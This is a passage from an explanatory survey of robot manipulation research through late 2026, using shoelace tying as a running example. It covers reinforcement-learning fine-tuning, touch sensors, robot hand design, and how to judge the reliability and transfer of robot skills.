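4. It labels the movement "good" if A is above a threshold, ε, and "bad" otherwise. Corrections by a person always count as good.
5. The policy trains on all the recordings again, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, the label is always set to "good".

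Over a stretch of N steps, the advantage is

A = r(t) + … + r(t + N − 1) + V(t + N) − V(t)

Suppose the value function estimates that 300 steps remain. Fifty steps later, it estimates 230. Then A = −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, which means the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original estimate. If the gripper had dropped the sock and the new estimate were 290, A would be −40. The final outcome alone could not distinguish these cases, because the robot might have picked the sock up again and still succeeded.

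Labelling the bad movements instead of deleting them lets the policy learn from them how objects behave without copying them later. The threshold, ε, must be chosen with care. An earlier method set it to zero and then exaggerated the difference between good and bad movements while the robot was working. The paper warns that too much exaggeration pushes movements to extremes and makes the robot aggressive.

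On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures. *CLIFT* also alternates between running the robot and fine-tuning the model, to turn a general Google DeepMind model into a specialist at particular humanoid tasks.

### Threading a shoelace

ByteDance Seed's *GR-RL* (December 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a two-armed robot on wheels to thread a real lace through the eyelets of a shoe. The team started with GR-3, its own VLA, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. This version succeeded 45.7 per cent of the time, and three further steps raised the rate.

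The first step was to remove the bad parts of the demonstrations. People threading a lace by remote control slow down, miss and try again, and a policy that copies everything learns to do the same. The team trained a second network, the critic, to score each movement. Nearly all the demonstrations ended in success, so the critic had few failures to learn from. To create more, they marked each moment when an operator began a new try and used the part just before it as a separate example, labelled a failure.

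The critic learned by comparing its score at one moment with its score at the next:

Q(t) → r(t) + γQ(t + 1)

The arrow means that training moves the score on the left towards the quantity on the right. The reward r is 1 when the lace is through the right eyelet and back on the table, and 0 otherwise. γ is again the discount factor. As training continues, the reward at the end gradually raises the scores of the movements that led to it. When an operator let the lace slip out of an eyelet, the critic's score fell sharply, then recovered when the second try worked. The team removed the segments with such drops and trained the policy on the rest, which raised the success rate to 61.6 per cent.

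In the second step, the team mirrored all the data left to right, including the images, the movements and the words in the instructions. This doubled the data without more recording, and the success rate rose to 72.7 per cent.

The robot practised only in the third step. GR-RL explores by changing the random numbers from which the policy generates its movements. Each set of starting numbers leads to a different but plausible attempt. The usual method, adding small random changes to the movements themselves, will almost never put a lace through a hole a few millimetres wide. A small network with 51.5 million weights learned to choose starting numbers that led to movements the critic scored highly. Half of its training data came from the two latest versions of the policy, and half from a store of older attempts. After about 150 practice runs, the success rate was 83.3 per cent.

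GR-RL cut failures by nearly 70 per cent, but practice accounts for less of that than the name suggests. Cleaning and mirroring the demonstrations added 27 of the 37.6 percentage points gained. Practice added the other 10.6, removing about two fifths of the remaining failures, which is still a large improvement for 150 runs.

The robot also recovered better from problems. When the lace slipped, it tried again, and when one end was trapped under the shoe, it first moved things into an easier position. But practice could also make its behaviour unstable, which ByteDance Seed calls behavioural drift. The team suspects that the small network may have too little capacity, or that a single reward at the end gives too little information about which of the many earlier choices led to success.

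CGTN's headline about tying shoelaces refers to GR-RL, a robot that threads laces through eyelets but does not tie a bow. Threading demands great precision, but the eyelets stay in place, and a threaded lace usually stays put while the robot lines up the next eyelet. The loops of a bow have no such support, and one slip can undo the whole bow, so a robot could master either skill without being able to do the other.

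### The newest models

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. One, a VLA, controls the robot. The other, which the company calls an embodied reasoning model, tracks the whole job, chooses the next step and checks whether each step worked. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report, describes a version of the VLA that could control several kinds of robot. The model's training included a technique called Motion Transfer, which lets it learn from combined recordings of robots with different bodies.

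*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version in July 2026. It could control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips, and it tied knots and sealed a ziplock bag using a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom. A smaller version could adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

Robots were still weak at fine work. gmagazine reports success rates of 32 to 92 per cent for tasks with multi-fingered hands. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* concluded from DeepMind's own figures that the robots were slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Kanishka Rao of DeepMind thought true dexterity was still a long way off, and noted that robots learn far less efficiently than people.

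In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) called the company's most capable VLA. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks. These included serving food with tongs, transferring liquids with a pipette and tying a bow on a gift box, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng). Success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than before, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster.

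The bow is the closest any of these general models has come to a shoelace, and it's a significant step because a ribbon has to go through much the same crossings. It is hard to tell how dependable the skill is, because the improvements are relative to earlier success rates. A 100 per cent increase could mean going from 40 to 80 per cent or from 10 to 20. The improvements also describe whole groups of tasks, so the rate for the bow could be well above or below the rest of its group. The figure that most news coverage led with, 96 per cent in a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, was for sorting rigid metal brackets.

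General-purpose AI models have also begun to help train robots. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Google used one, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse why robots had failed.

Skills now transfer between robots to some extent. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller, hobby-grade ones. The model had used the industrial arms before, but only for other tasks, and it had to adapt its folding to suit them. If lace tying transferred in the same way, a laboratory with new robot hands would not have to record thousands of bows again.

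A language model can also control a robot directly. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra disposed of rubbish, took a cup from a cabinet, pushed a chair, and opened a door and went through it. It set targets for the arms, torso and base through an interface, and other software worked out how to reach them. In the December 2025 comparison, by contrast, the model without robot pretraining had to produce the detailed movements itself, and it completed nothing. Setting targets is enough for pushing a chair, but pulling a fold of lace through a half-closed loop depends much more on what happens between targets.

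## Touch, force and the design of hands

Most of the policies described so far used camera images and joint positions, without any signal from the fingertips. People rely heavily on touch for the same tasks, and many can tie a shoe in the dark. Roboticists disagree about whether robots need touch too. The question matters for laces because the grippers hide the most delicate part of the bow from the cameras.

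### What human fingertips detect

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, cites these figures in his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. He took them from a review of work by Roland Johansson, who has studied touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden.

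The receptors come in four kinds.

| Receptor | When it fires | Patch of skin | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel cell complex | Throughout a contact | Small | Gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture |
| Meissner corpuscle | When pressure changes | Small | Faint vibrations as an object starts to slip |
| Ruffini ending | Throughout a contact | Large | Stretching of the skin |
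| Pacinian corpuscle | When pressure changes | Large | Rapid vibration |

Someone pinching the base of a loop can feel where the two strands lie, which way they pull and whether one has begun to slide. Muscles and tendons also have sensors. Those in the tendons respond to tension, so a person tightening a half-knot can feel how hard they are pulling.

Johansson's laboratory filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times as long. She failed several times to get a match out of the box, then couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table. She finally straightened the matches in the box, got hold of one and fumbled it into position.

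The films show one person doing one task, apparently without any practice at working with numb fingers. She still managed to light the match, though slowly, because she could see it and feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. A robot with cameras and no force sensing has less sensory information than she did, but it can train on far more attempts.

### Brooks's argument about video

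Brooks used this research to argue against plans announced by Figure and Tesla to teach humanoid robots manual skills from videos of people doing chores. He says people make such plans because they believe that learning directly from huge amounts of data has already worked for speech, images and text. In all three cases, he argues, engineers had first put the raw signal into a form that suited the learning.

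Speech software, for example, usually processes a recording before learning from it. A typical program boosts the high frequencies, which are important for consonants, cuts the recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures how much sound each frame contains in each frequency band. An image network receives pixels arranged in a grid. Its first layers apply the same weights everywhere, so it can recognise a cat in any corner of the picture. This design goes back to research on the brains of cats and monkeys. A language model receives text as tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and converts each one into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that reflects how similar it is to other tokens.

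Brooks says people developed these formats so that others could hear, see or read something at another place and time. Telephone engineers who compressed a call could check whether the listener still understood it, which showed whether the signal kept everything needed to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, send it somewhere else and let another person feel it, so engineers have no established format for touch and no quick way to find out whether their data leaves out something essential. Since human dexterity depends on touch, Brooks concludes that training on video alone will not produce it.

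He also doubts that a policy is the right thing to learn, because people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. As an example of better data collection, he describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres away and moves the robot's fingers by moving their own. The wearer feels the forces on the robot's joints while sensors in its fingers and palm record the contact.

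The historical part of this argument is weaker than the part about telephones. Three cases are not enough to establish a rule, and many vision networks no longer use the design Brooks describes. Those in recent robot models often cut the picture into squares and learn most of the rest from data. But engineers can't play touch data back to a person to check it, and that is a real problem. They have to train a robot and see whether it succeeds, and a robot can fail for many reasons besides bad touch data.

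### How a wrist camera can show force

Brooks's essay quotes a list by Benjie Holson, who works closely with him, of what robots trained on demonstrations lacked: force feedback at the wrists, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than about 1 to 3 centimetres. Holson had also set the challenges of using a key and spreading peanut butter, and he thought both would need force sensors. Three months after the essay, Physical Intelligence's robot did both tasks without them. Holson then told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with cameras and simple grippers.

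Holson's explanation is that a camera on the wrist, very close to the fingers, can show forces through the things they bend. When the gripper closes on an object, the rubber on its fingers deforms. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife flexes and the bread squashes. For small movements, force is roughly proportional to bending:

F = k·x

Here x is the distance the part bends and k is its stiffness. Suppose a rubber fingertip has a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, and each pixel of the camera image covers 0.1 millimetres. A shift of one pixel then corresponds to 0.2 newtons, about the weight of 20 grams. The policy can learn from the demonstrations what people did next when the knife looked bent by a certain amount, without calculating the force.

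A policy can judge force from camera images only if the force visibly bends or moves something. A steel key in a steel lock barely bends, so the useful signs probably come from the rubber fingers bending or the key tilting between them. The policy also depends on the rubber having the same stiffness as in training. With stiffer rubber, the same image corresponds to a larger force.

The force on a lace is hard to judge by sight. A slack lace changes shape a lot as the robot pulls it, but a taut one hardly stretches, so a pull of 15 newtons looks much like a pull of 5. The rubber fingertips would still deform, but the jaws hide the spot where the fingertips press on the lace.

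### What the camera-only results leave out

Every successful task in those results was one that people can demonstrate largely by eye, because the robots learned from people operating them by remote control and had no force measurements to pass back to the operators. A task that people do mainly by feel would produce few good demonstrations, and a developer would probably drop it, so the tasks in those results were not a random sample of manual work.

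Finding keys in a pocket is one example. When Scientific American asked how a robot could do such tasks without a sense of touch, Holson said that nobody knew yet. He said touch sensors were much less advanced than cameras, more expensive and more delicate.

Cameras also provide too little information for lifting. A closed mini-fridge looks the same full or empty, so a robot can't see how hard it will have to lift. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, describes how Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, squats to pick one up and carries it using its arms, legs and torso. Brooks similarly points out that people often use their elbows, legs and the fronts of their bodies in manual work.

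The results refute the idea that a robot must sense force to use a key or spread peanut butter, but they don't test Brooks's main claim, which is about learning general dexterity from videos of people. Physical Intelligence's robots learned from recordings of robot movements, needed new demonstrations for every task, and succeeded in only about half their attempts. FACT learned to tie shoes partly from recordings of people, but those people wore gloves that measured pressure. So the claim still stands in late 2026, although it looks weaker than it did, because Holson had chosen his challenges to be too hard for robots with only cameras and simple grippers.

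### How a robot fingertip senses touch

One common type of touch sensor is an array of tiny capacitors, each consisting of two conducting plates with a soft layer between them. Capacitance measures how much charge the plates hold at a given voltage:

C = εA/d

A capacitive touch sensor detects pressure by measuring the capacitance between two plates, C = εA/d, where A is the area of the plates, d is the gap between them, and ε depends on the material in the gap. Pressing the plates 10 per cent closer together raises the capacitance by about 11 per cent. An array of these sensors produces a map of pressure, and if the pattern moves across the map, the object is probably slipping.

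*ARISTO Hand Gives Robots a Human Touch* describes a research hand whose fingers combine such a pad with a rigid fingernail. The nail is attached to a sensor that measures forces along three axes and twisting around them, which makes the nail good for scraping, levering and working with thin edges. The hand also estimates force from the current in its motors, since a motor that pushes harder draws more current.

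Other fingertips contain a small camera that films the soft skin from the inside as it deforms. This turns touch into images, which engineers can process with networks developed for vision. It partly provides the format that Brooks considers missing.

There is some evidence that images from touch sensors help even a general-purpose AI model control a robot. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the model controlled a robot with and without these images. With them, success rose from 30 to 90 per cent on one task, from 60 to 100 on another and from 80 to 100 on a third, but these were among the tasks where touch helped, so the figures overstate its average benefit. In one attempt to pull a key out of a lock, the model without touch kept turning the key at the same depth. With touch, the images showed the edge of the contact deforming, so the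 model relaxed the twist and pulled once the contact was round again.

Camera fingertips give a lot of detail but are slower than skin. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second can't properly capture vibrations faster than 30 a second. Pacinian corpuscles, the vibration sensors in human skin, are most sensitive at around 250 a second.

### Experiments with and without touch

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, tested directly whether a wrist camera can replace touch. On three real, contact-heavy tasks, they changed only the sensors and kept the demonstrations, network design and training settings the same. Adding wrist cameras raised the success rate by 18.3 to 28.3 percentage points, while adding cheap touch sensors to the fingers instead raised it by 31.7 to 60 points. Touch sensors did better on all three tasks, though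 the difference was statistically significant on only two.

Holson was right that wrist cameras help, but touch helped more in this experiment. Yang and colleagues point out that a contact can stay hidden even from a wrist camera.

Touch data is scarce, as Brooks says, but a robot may not need much of it. *SimpleTouch* (2026) adds touch to a vision-language-action model pretrained without touch data. With 50 demonstrations per task, it averaged 77.5 per cent success on six benchmark tasks. On four real tasks it averaged 71.3 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for FTP-1, a policy pretrained on a large amount of touch data. Still, that pretraining seemed to teach FTP-1 to often probe an object before committing to a movement, which helps when it is unclear whether the robot has made contact.

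Researchers can also generate touch data. *ViTacWorld* (2026) uses a model that produces camera images and matching touch readings for imagined attempts at a task. A version of π0.5 with touch sensors averaged 43 per cent on four real tasks after training on human demonstrations alone. Adding data in two rounds raised this to 67.5 and then 79.5 per cent. A camera-only version trained on the same attempts did worse on every task at every stage. But touch alone was not enough. A simpler policy without π0.5's pretraining averaged only 17 per cent with touch and human demonstrations.

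Touch data from training can help a robot even if it has no touch sensors when it does the job. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that uses touch measurements during training but only cameras afterwards. On four real tasks, it succeeded in 72.5 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for a policy trained without touch data.

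| Task with dimmed images | No touch (π0.5) | Touch in training only | Touch throughout (SimpleTouch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting balls | 65% | 85% | 100% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Wiping a board | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| Moving chips | 35% | 80% | 90% |
| Average | 38.75% | 66.25% | 73.75% |

The camera images must have contained information about contact that the policy trained with touch data learned to use and the ordinary policy did not. If this holds more widely, Brooks may be right that robots need touch data to learn from, even if many of them can work without touch sensors. Precise insertion remains hard, and every version failed with the USB plug at least three quarters of the time.

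Touch doesn't always help. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) compares two camera-only policies with two that also use touch, on everyday tasks such as opening a door. All four turned the doorknob nearly every time, but none scored above 56.7 per cent on any other task. The camera-only policies had trouble making and keeping contact, lining things up precisely and avoiding dangerous force. The touch policies did not consistently fix these problems and often did worse. One of them was FTP-1, which had come second in the SimpleTouch experiment.

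The benchmark deserves considerable weight because the more favourable results come from papers that introduce their own touch methods. Adding a sensor gives a policy more inputs, and a few dozen demonstrations may not be enough for it to learn to use them. Timing could also be a problem, since people tighten a slipping grip within about a tenth of a second, much less time than a one-second action chunk takes.

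None of these experiments involved tying a bow. The closest evidence comes from STRING, which had only cameras on the real robot and failed mostly in the final pull, when the force on the lace matters most.

### Why a good hand is hard to build

Engineers developed the two-jaw gripper in the mid-1960s, and according to Brooks it is still the dominant robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but in 2025 Brooks judged that none was strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use.

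Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*). The magazine judged that fitting everything into a hand of human size makes it very fragile or very expensive, and probably both, and that such hands are useful only for research and demonstrations for now.

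Much of the difficulty comes from the motors. A motor small enough to fit in a finger is fast but weak, so engineers add gears. A gear ratio of N multiplies the motor's turning force by N, but anything that pushes on the fingertip must overcome N times the motor's friction, plus the friction of the gears. The motor's resistance to changes in speed, as felt at the finger, is multiplied by N², or 10,000 at a ratio of 100 to 1. *NEO's Hands* (2026), by the humanoid maker 1X, explains that at the usual ratios of 100 or 200 to 1, friction absorbs the contact forces before they reach the motor. The robot then can't use its motors to sense what its fingers are pressing on.

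With a gear ratio of 10 to 1, the robot can sense much smaller forces than at 100 to 1, but the motor has to produce ten times as much turning force. That takes a bigger motor, and a finger has little room for one. 1X puts the motors in the forearm, where they pull on tendons that run through the wrist, and uses ratios between about 5 to 1 and 15 to 1. Its hand has 25 degrees of freedom, including three at the wrist, and a skin that measures pressure and sideways force. The company says the wrist joints have lasted well beyond 2 million cycles under heavy loads. A joint making ten movements a minute for eight hours a day would take a little over a year to reach 2 million cycles.

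Boston Dynamics kept the motors in the joints and used fewer of them. Its new Atlas hand, shown in October 2026, has four fingers, counting the thumb, and 13 degrees of freedom. The old one had three fingers and seven degrees of freedom. Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* that, to find out whether a little finger was worth having, staff fastened their own to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. They decided that the benefit didn't justify three more motors.

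Boston Dynamics' technology chief says in Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) that the little finger would also have added cost, bulk and another source of breakdowns. A hand with more motors is more likely to have one fail. If each motor independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, a hand with 13 motors has a 77 per cent chance of getting through the year without a failure (0.98¹³). With 16 motors the chance is 72 per cent, and with 25 it is 60 per cent. Boston Dynamics built the motors as replaceable modules to make failures easier to repair.

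The hand is about the size of a large human one and can carry more than 45 kilograms. It has to stay in one piece if the robot hits it on a table or falls over, as an engineer explains in Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist Meet Karl*. The hand also had to be easy to simulate accurately, so that policies trained in simulation would transfer. OpenAI's experience with its Rubik's Cube hand suggests that ease of simulation is worth some sacrifice in other qualities.

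Atlas's hand is meant for drills and welding torches. The best recent example of a robot hand working with something closer to a shoelace is the OmniHand 3 Ultra, from the Chinese company Agilink. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the master embroiderer Fu Xianghong trained it to split silk strands, thread a needle, stretch fabric over a frame and stitch.

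Splitting silk is especially difficult, Antipov (2026) explains in *Силикон, оптика и 300 датчиков*, because one finger has to separate a strand while the others hold the thread tight. When the hand twists fibres together, the fingers must grip them but still let them turn. The hand has 21 degrees of freedom, and its motors drive the joints without cables. Cameras inside the fingertips detect pressure and slip, and the palm has 300 sensing elements. Agilink gives the hand's positioning accuracy as 0.2 millimetres, a tenth of the width of a thin lace. The demonstration shows that a robot hand can make these fine movements, but not how often it fails.

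Agilink has shipped more than 15,000 hands, according to a company press release carried in Thailand Business News' *Chinese robot hand learns Suzhou embroidery* (2026). That is a lot for a product supposedly limited to research and demonstrations, although laboratories and robot makers may well have bought most of them. AGIBOT, the company that Agilink split off from, lists an earlier model at $14,610 on its *OmniHand* page. A pair would cost nearly 50 times the budget of the shoe-tying machine that students built at Davis.

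1X says that with its new hand, only a lack of data limits what its robots can do. That is a sales claim, but the shoelace results also suggest that the hand is not the main obstacle. The robot with the highest success rate at tying bows had simple two-jaw grippers. The two later systems with five-fingered hands did worse, although they also had far less shoelace data.

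## From a filmed success to dependable work

A film of a robot tying a shoe shows that the robot has done it at least once. Anyone who wants to depend on the robot also needs to know its success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which it completes the whole task, and its speed compared with a person's. They also need to know how much human help it gets, including from people who reset the scene or take over the controls, and how well the skill transfers to objects and places not in the training data.

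A video establishes none of these. A robot that succeeds one time in five, like one of the shoe-tying systems of late 2026, has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and its makers can publish only a successful attempt. They can also speed up the film. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, note that companies often showed robots tidying bedrooms at up to ten times the real speed. In some of the most impressive films of humanoid robots, a person is controlling the robot remotely, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A viewer also can't tell whether the robot learned the task in the same room with the same shoe.

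Because of Moravec's paradox, viewers also misjudge which tasks are difficult. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, including himself, are "not very good at judging progress in robotics".

### How failures add up

Suppose tying a bow takes eight steps and the robot gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all eight right is

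0.95⁸ = 0.66

so a robot that looks competent at every step still fails to tie a third of its bows. To succeed 99 per cent of the time overall, it would need a success rate of 0.99^(1/8), or about 99.87 per cent, at each step. That is one failure in about 800 attempts at a step instead of one in 20.

The steps are not quite independent, because an awkward lace makes all of them harder. Failures therefore tend to occur in the same attempts, and more bows succeed than the product of the steps' success rates predicts. The product is exact, however, if each rate counts only the attempts that reached that step. The one-armed system that tied overhand knots in 2025 had success rates of 94, 87 and 62 per cent for its three moves. These multiply to 51 per cent, and the system tied 8 knots in 16 attempts.

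The calculation changes a great deal if the robot can notice a mistake and repair it. Let p be the chance that a step works, and d the chance that the robot notices a failure and gets the lace back to where it can try again. If it can keep trying, the step eventually works with probability

p + p(1 − p)d + p(1 − p)²d² + … = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, this comes to 98.96 per cent for each step and 92 per cent for all eight. Repairing four fifths of its mistakes would raise the robot's success rate from 66 to 92 per cent without improving its basic movements. To reach 99 per cent this way, it would have to repair about 98 per cent of its mistakes.

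This assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first, which is more realistic for towels than for laces. A robot that drops the corner of a towel can pick it up again. If the first loop of a bow collapses, the robot has to go back several steps and may have to undo a tangle. It also has to notice the mistake, and a wrong wrap is easy to miss. Every repair takes time, so retrying can make a robot more reliable but slower.

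### How much twenty trials can show

A success rate measured in a few trials is only a rough estimate of the true one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p̂ is the share of trials that succeeded, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The 2024 shoe-tying policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the laces laid out neatly, so p̂ is 0.7 and the interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about one in seven to about one in two.

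Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many trials. High reliability is especially hard to prove, because a robot that fails one time in ten still has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than 1 per cent of the time, a laboratory needs about 300 consecutive trials without a failure.

Few laboratories run that many trials. A language model can answer thousands of test questions unattended, but as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out, robot trials require expensive hardware and extra work to reset the scene. For laces, somebody has to untie the shoe and lay everything out again.

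The interval also accounts only for chance variation. Twenty trials with one shoe, or even 2,000, can't show how well the robot would do with a different shoe.

### Epoch AI's assessment

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by looking for evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer. Three of the tasks involved moving from place to place, which robots already do commercially. The other 11 involved handling objects.

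| Grade | Meaning | Handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Inserting small objects, connecting cables inside a PC, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the required skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting packages |
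| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | None |
| Production deployment | Robots are in commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses |

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking was over 99 per cent reliable, and possibly 99.9 per cent. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't manage an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, though an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) gives the fleet's current rate as about 800,000 boxes a week. At that volume, 99 per cent reliability would mean about 8,000 problem boxes a week, and 99.9 per cent would mean about 800.

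Laundry and tidying were the most advanced household tasks. Physical Intelligence reported 95 per cent success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75 per cent for harder items such as jeans. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. No company had yet used a robot commercially on the full range of ordinary clothes.

Demonstrations of small-object insertion included turning a key, putting earphones in their case, and Google DeepMind's shoe tying, which took the robot about four times as long as it takes a person. None of the demonstrations showed a robot applying its skill to new objects. Rivière and Denain noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. They thought the shoe-tying skill might carry over to other shoes because laces are similar in shape.

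Robot arms were preparing meat for professional chefs at about 60 per cent of human speed, after people had peeled and cut the ingredients. No general-purpose robot had made a pasta dish or a salad. Cooking mistakes are also hard to fix, since a robot can't reverse the overcooking of a steak. In the best demonstration of furniture assembly, a robot held one type of plank in position while a person drove in the screws. The robot that built an IKEA chair in 2018 would not have met Epoch AI's standard, which requires a robot to assemble a piece of furniture it has not trained on.

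Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer is the main bottleneck. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can work while its owner is out. A company can raise the success rate by collecting more data in one setting, which is worthwhile in a warehouse that stays the same for years. In a home, the data goes out of date when the owner buys new pans or moves the furniture. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) also calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics.

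The argument about speed is a little optimistic. A robot working twenty hours matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it reaches 40 per cent of human speed, and most of the robots in the assessment were slower than that. The argument about transfer is stronger, and some of the best evidence for it came out five months later.

In *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the home-robot company Sunday reports that it trained a policy to fold clothes using only a small amount of task data. The policy succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts in the environments where the company had collected the data, and in 14 per cent elsewhere. A second policy, first pretrained at large scale, succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts in both. Each figure comes from 50 attempts. Testing only in familiar environments would have made the two policies look almost equally good.

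### Robots that work long shifts

Most working robots avoid the transfer problem. Engineers give them one job in a clearly defined space, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. For example, the Californian company DYNA Robotics makes folding robots, each with two fixed arms. They run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses, heise online reports. A purpose-built towel folder from the French company Gobano Robotics works an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *Robots are finally folding towels*.

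| Job | Success | Objects | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA, 24-hour test | 99.4% | More than 850 napkins | One fixed workstation |
| DYNA, three months of commercial work | 99% accepted | Over 200,000 towels, for ten clients | Commercial laundry |
| Gobano, 18-hour shift | 99.5% | White towels from a heap | One industrial laundry |
| Google DeepMind and Mercedes-Benz, November 2026 trial | 96% | Rigid metal brackets | Two car plants |

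DYNA's napkin folder worked at 60 per cent of a person's speed, and Gobano's robot reached 68 per cent of a worker's throughput. Gobano's robot may well be fast enough for a laundry, because in 18 hours it would fold about as many towels as a person could in 12, or one and a half ordinary shifts.

These runs are strong evidence that robots can learn to handle cloth dependably. The towels arrive crumpled in different ways, so the robots aren't repeating a fixed movement. But the towels are much the same size and shape, and the robot never has to identify what it has picked up. Mistakes also do little harm. Even if the laundry's clients had sent back 1 per cent of DYNA's 200,000 towels, only those 2,000 would have needed refolding.

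Long runs test whether a robot can recover when something goes wrong, which short trials mostly don't. DYNA, which had an obvious interest in the comparison, said in an announcement published by RoboticsTomorrow (2025) that other models often reached a state they could not recover from after an hour or two. The problem is real, because even a robot that does a task every two minutes and gets permanently stuck only once in 100 tasks will run for about three hours and twenty minutes on average before somebody has to step in. Gobano considers its robot's ability to notice and correct mistakes a core part of the system, and its founder wrote that the robots "try, fail sometimes, but eventually get there".

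The Mercedes-Benz success rate was lower, with one failure in every 25 attempts, even though the brackets were rigid. This is probably because Google DeepMind was testing a general-purpose model, while DYNA and Gobano had refined their systems for a particular job. The comparison suggests that having a narrow, stable task can matter more for reliability than whether the object is soft. Models can also be highly reliable at more intricate jobs than handling flat cloth. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes one such model, from the company Generalist.

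A robot can run for a long time without breaking down and still make mistakes in its work. In May 2026 three of Figure's humanoids sorted packages on a livestream for 200 hours, turning each one so that its barcode faced down. The "200 hours without failures" in heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* means that the hardware did not break down, which is impressive for a humanoid, but it doesn't count packages turned the wrong way. In an earlier one-hour demonstration of a similar job, Rivière and Denain put the accuracy at about 95 per cent and the speed at a quarter of an average worker's.

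### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The two best tests of transfer to new homes in 2026 gave very different success rates. Sunday tested its wheeled robot, Memo, on folding clothes in homes where it had collected no data. Memo took each garment from a pile or a basket, folded it on a bed and added it to a stack. It succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 98.2 to 99.6. The test covered nine types of garment in sizes from XXS to 8XL, but left out socks, underwear and bras. Blouses had the lowest rate, with 18 successes in 19.

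Sunday ran the test itself, but it took more care than most companies do. It fixed the scope and scoring rules beforehand, had a second person review every grade, and published a video of each attempt. The median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. A load of 30 would take a little over an hour, with about a 76 per cent chance that every garment ended up folded.

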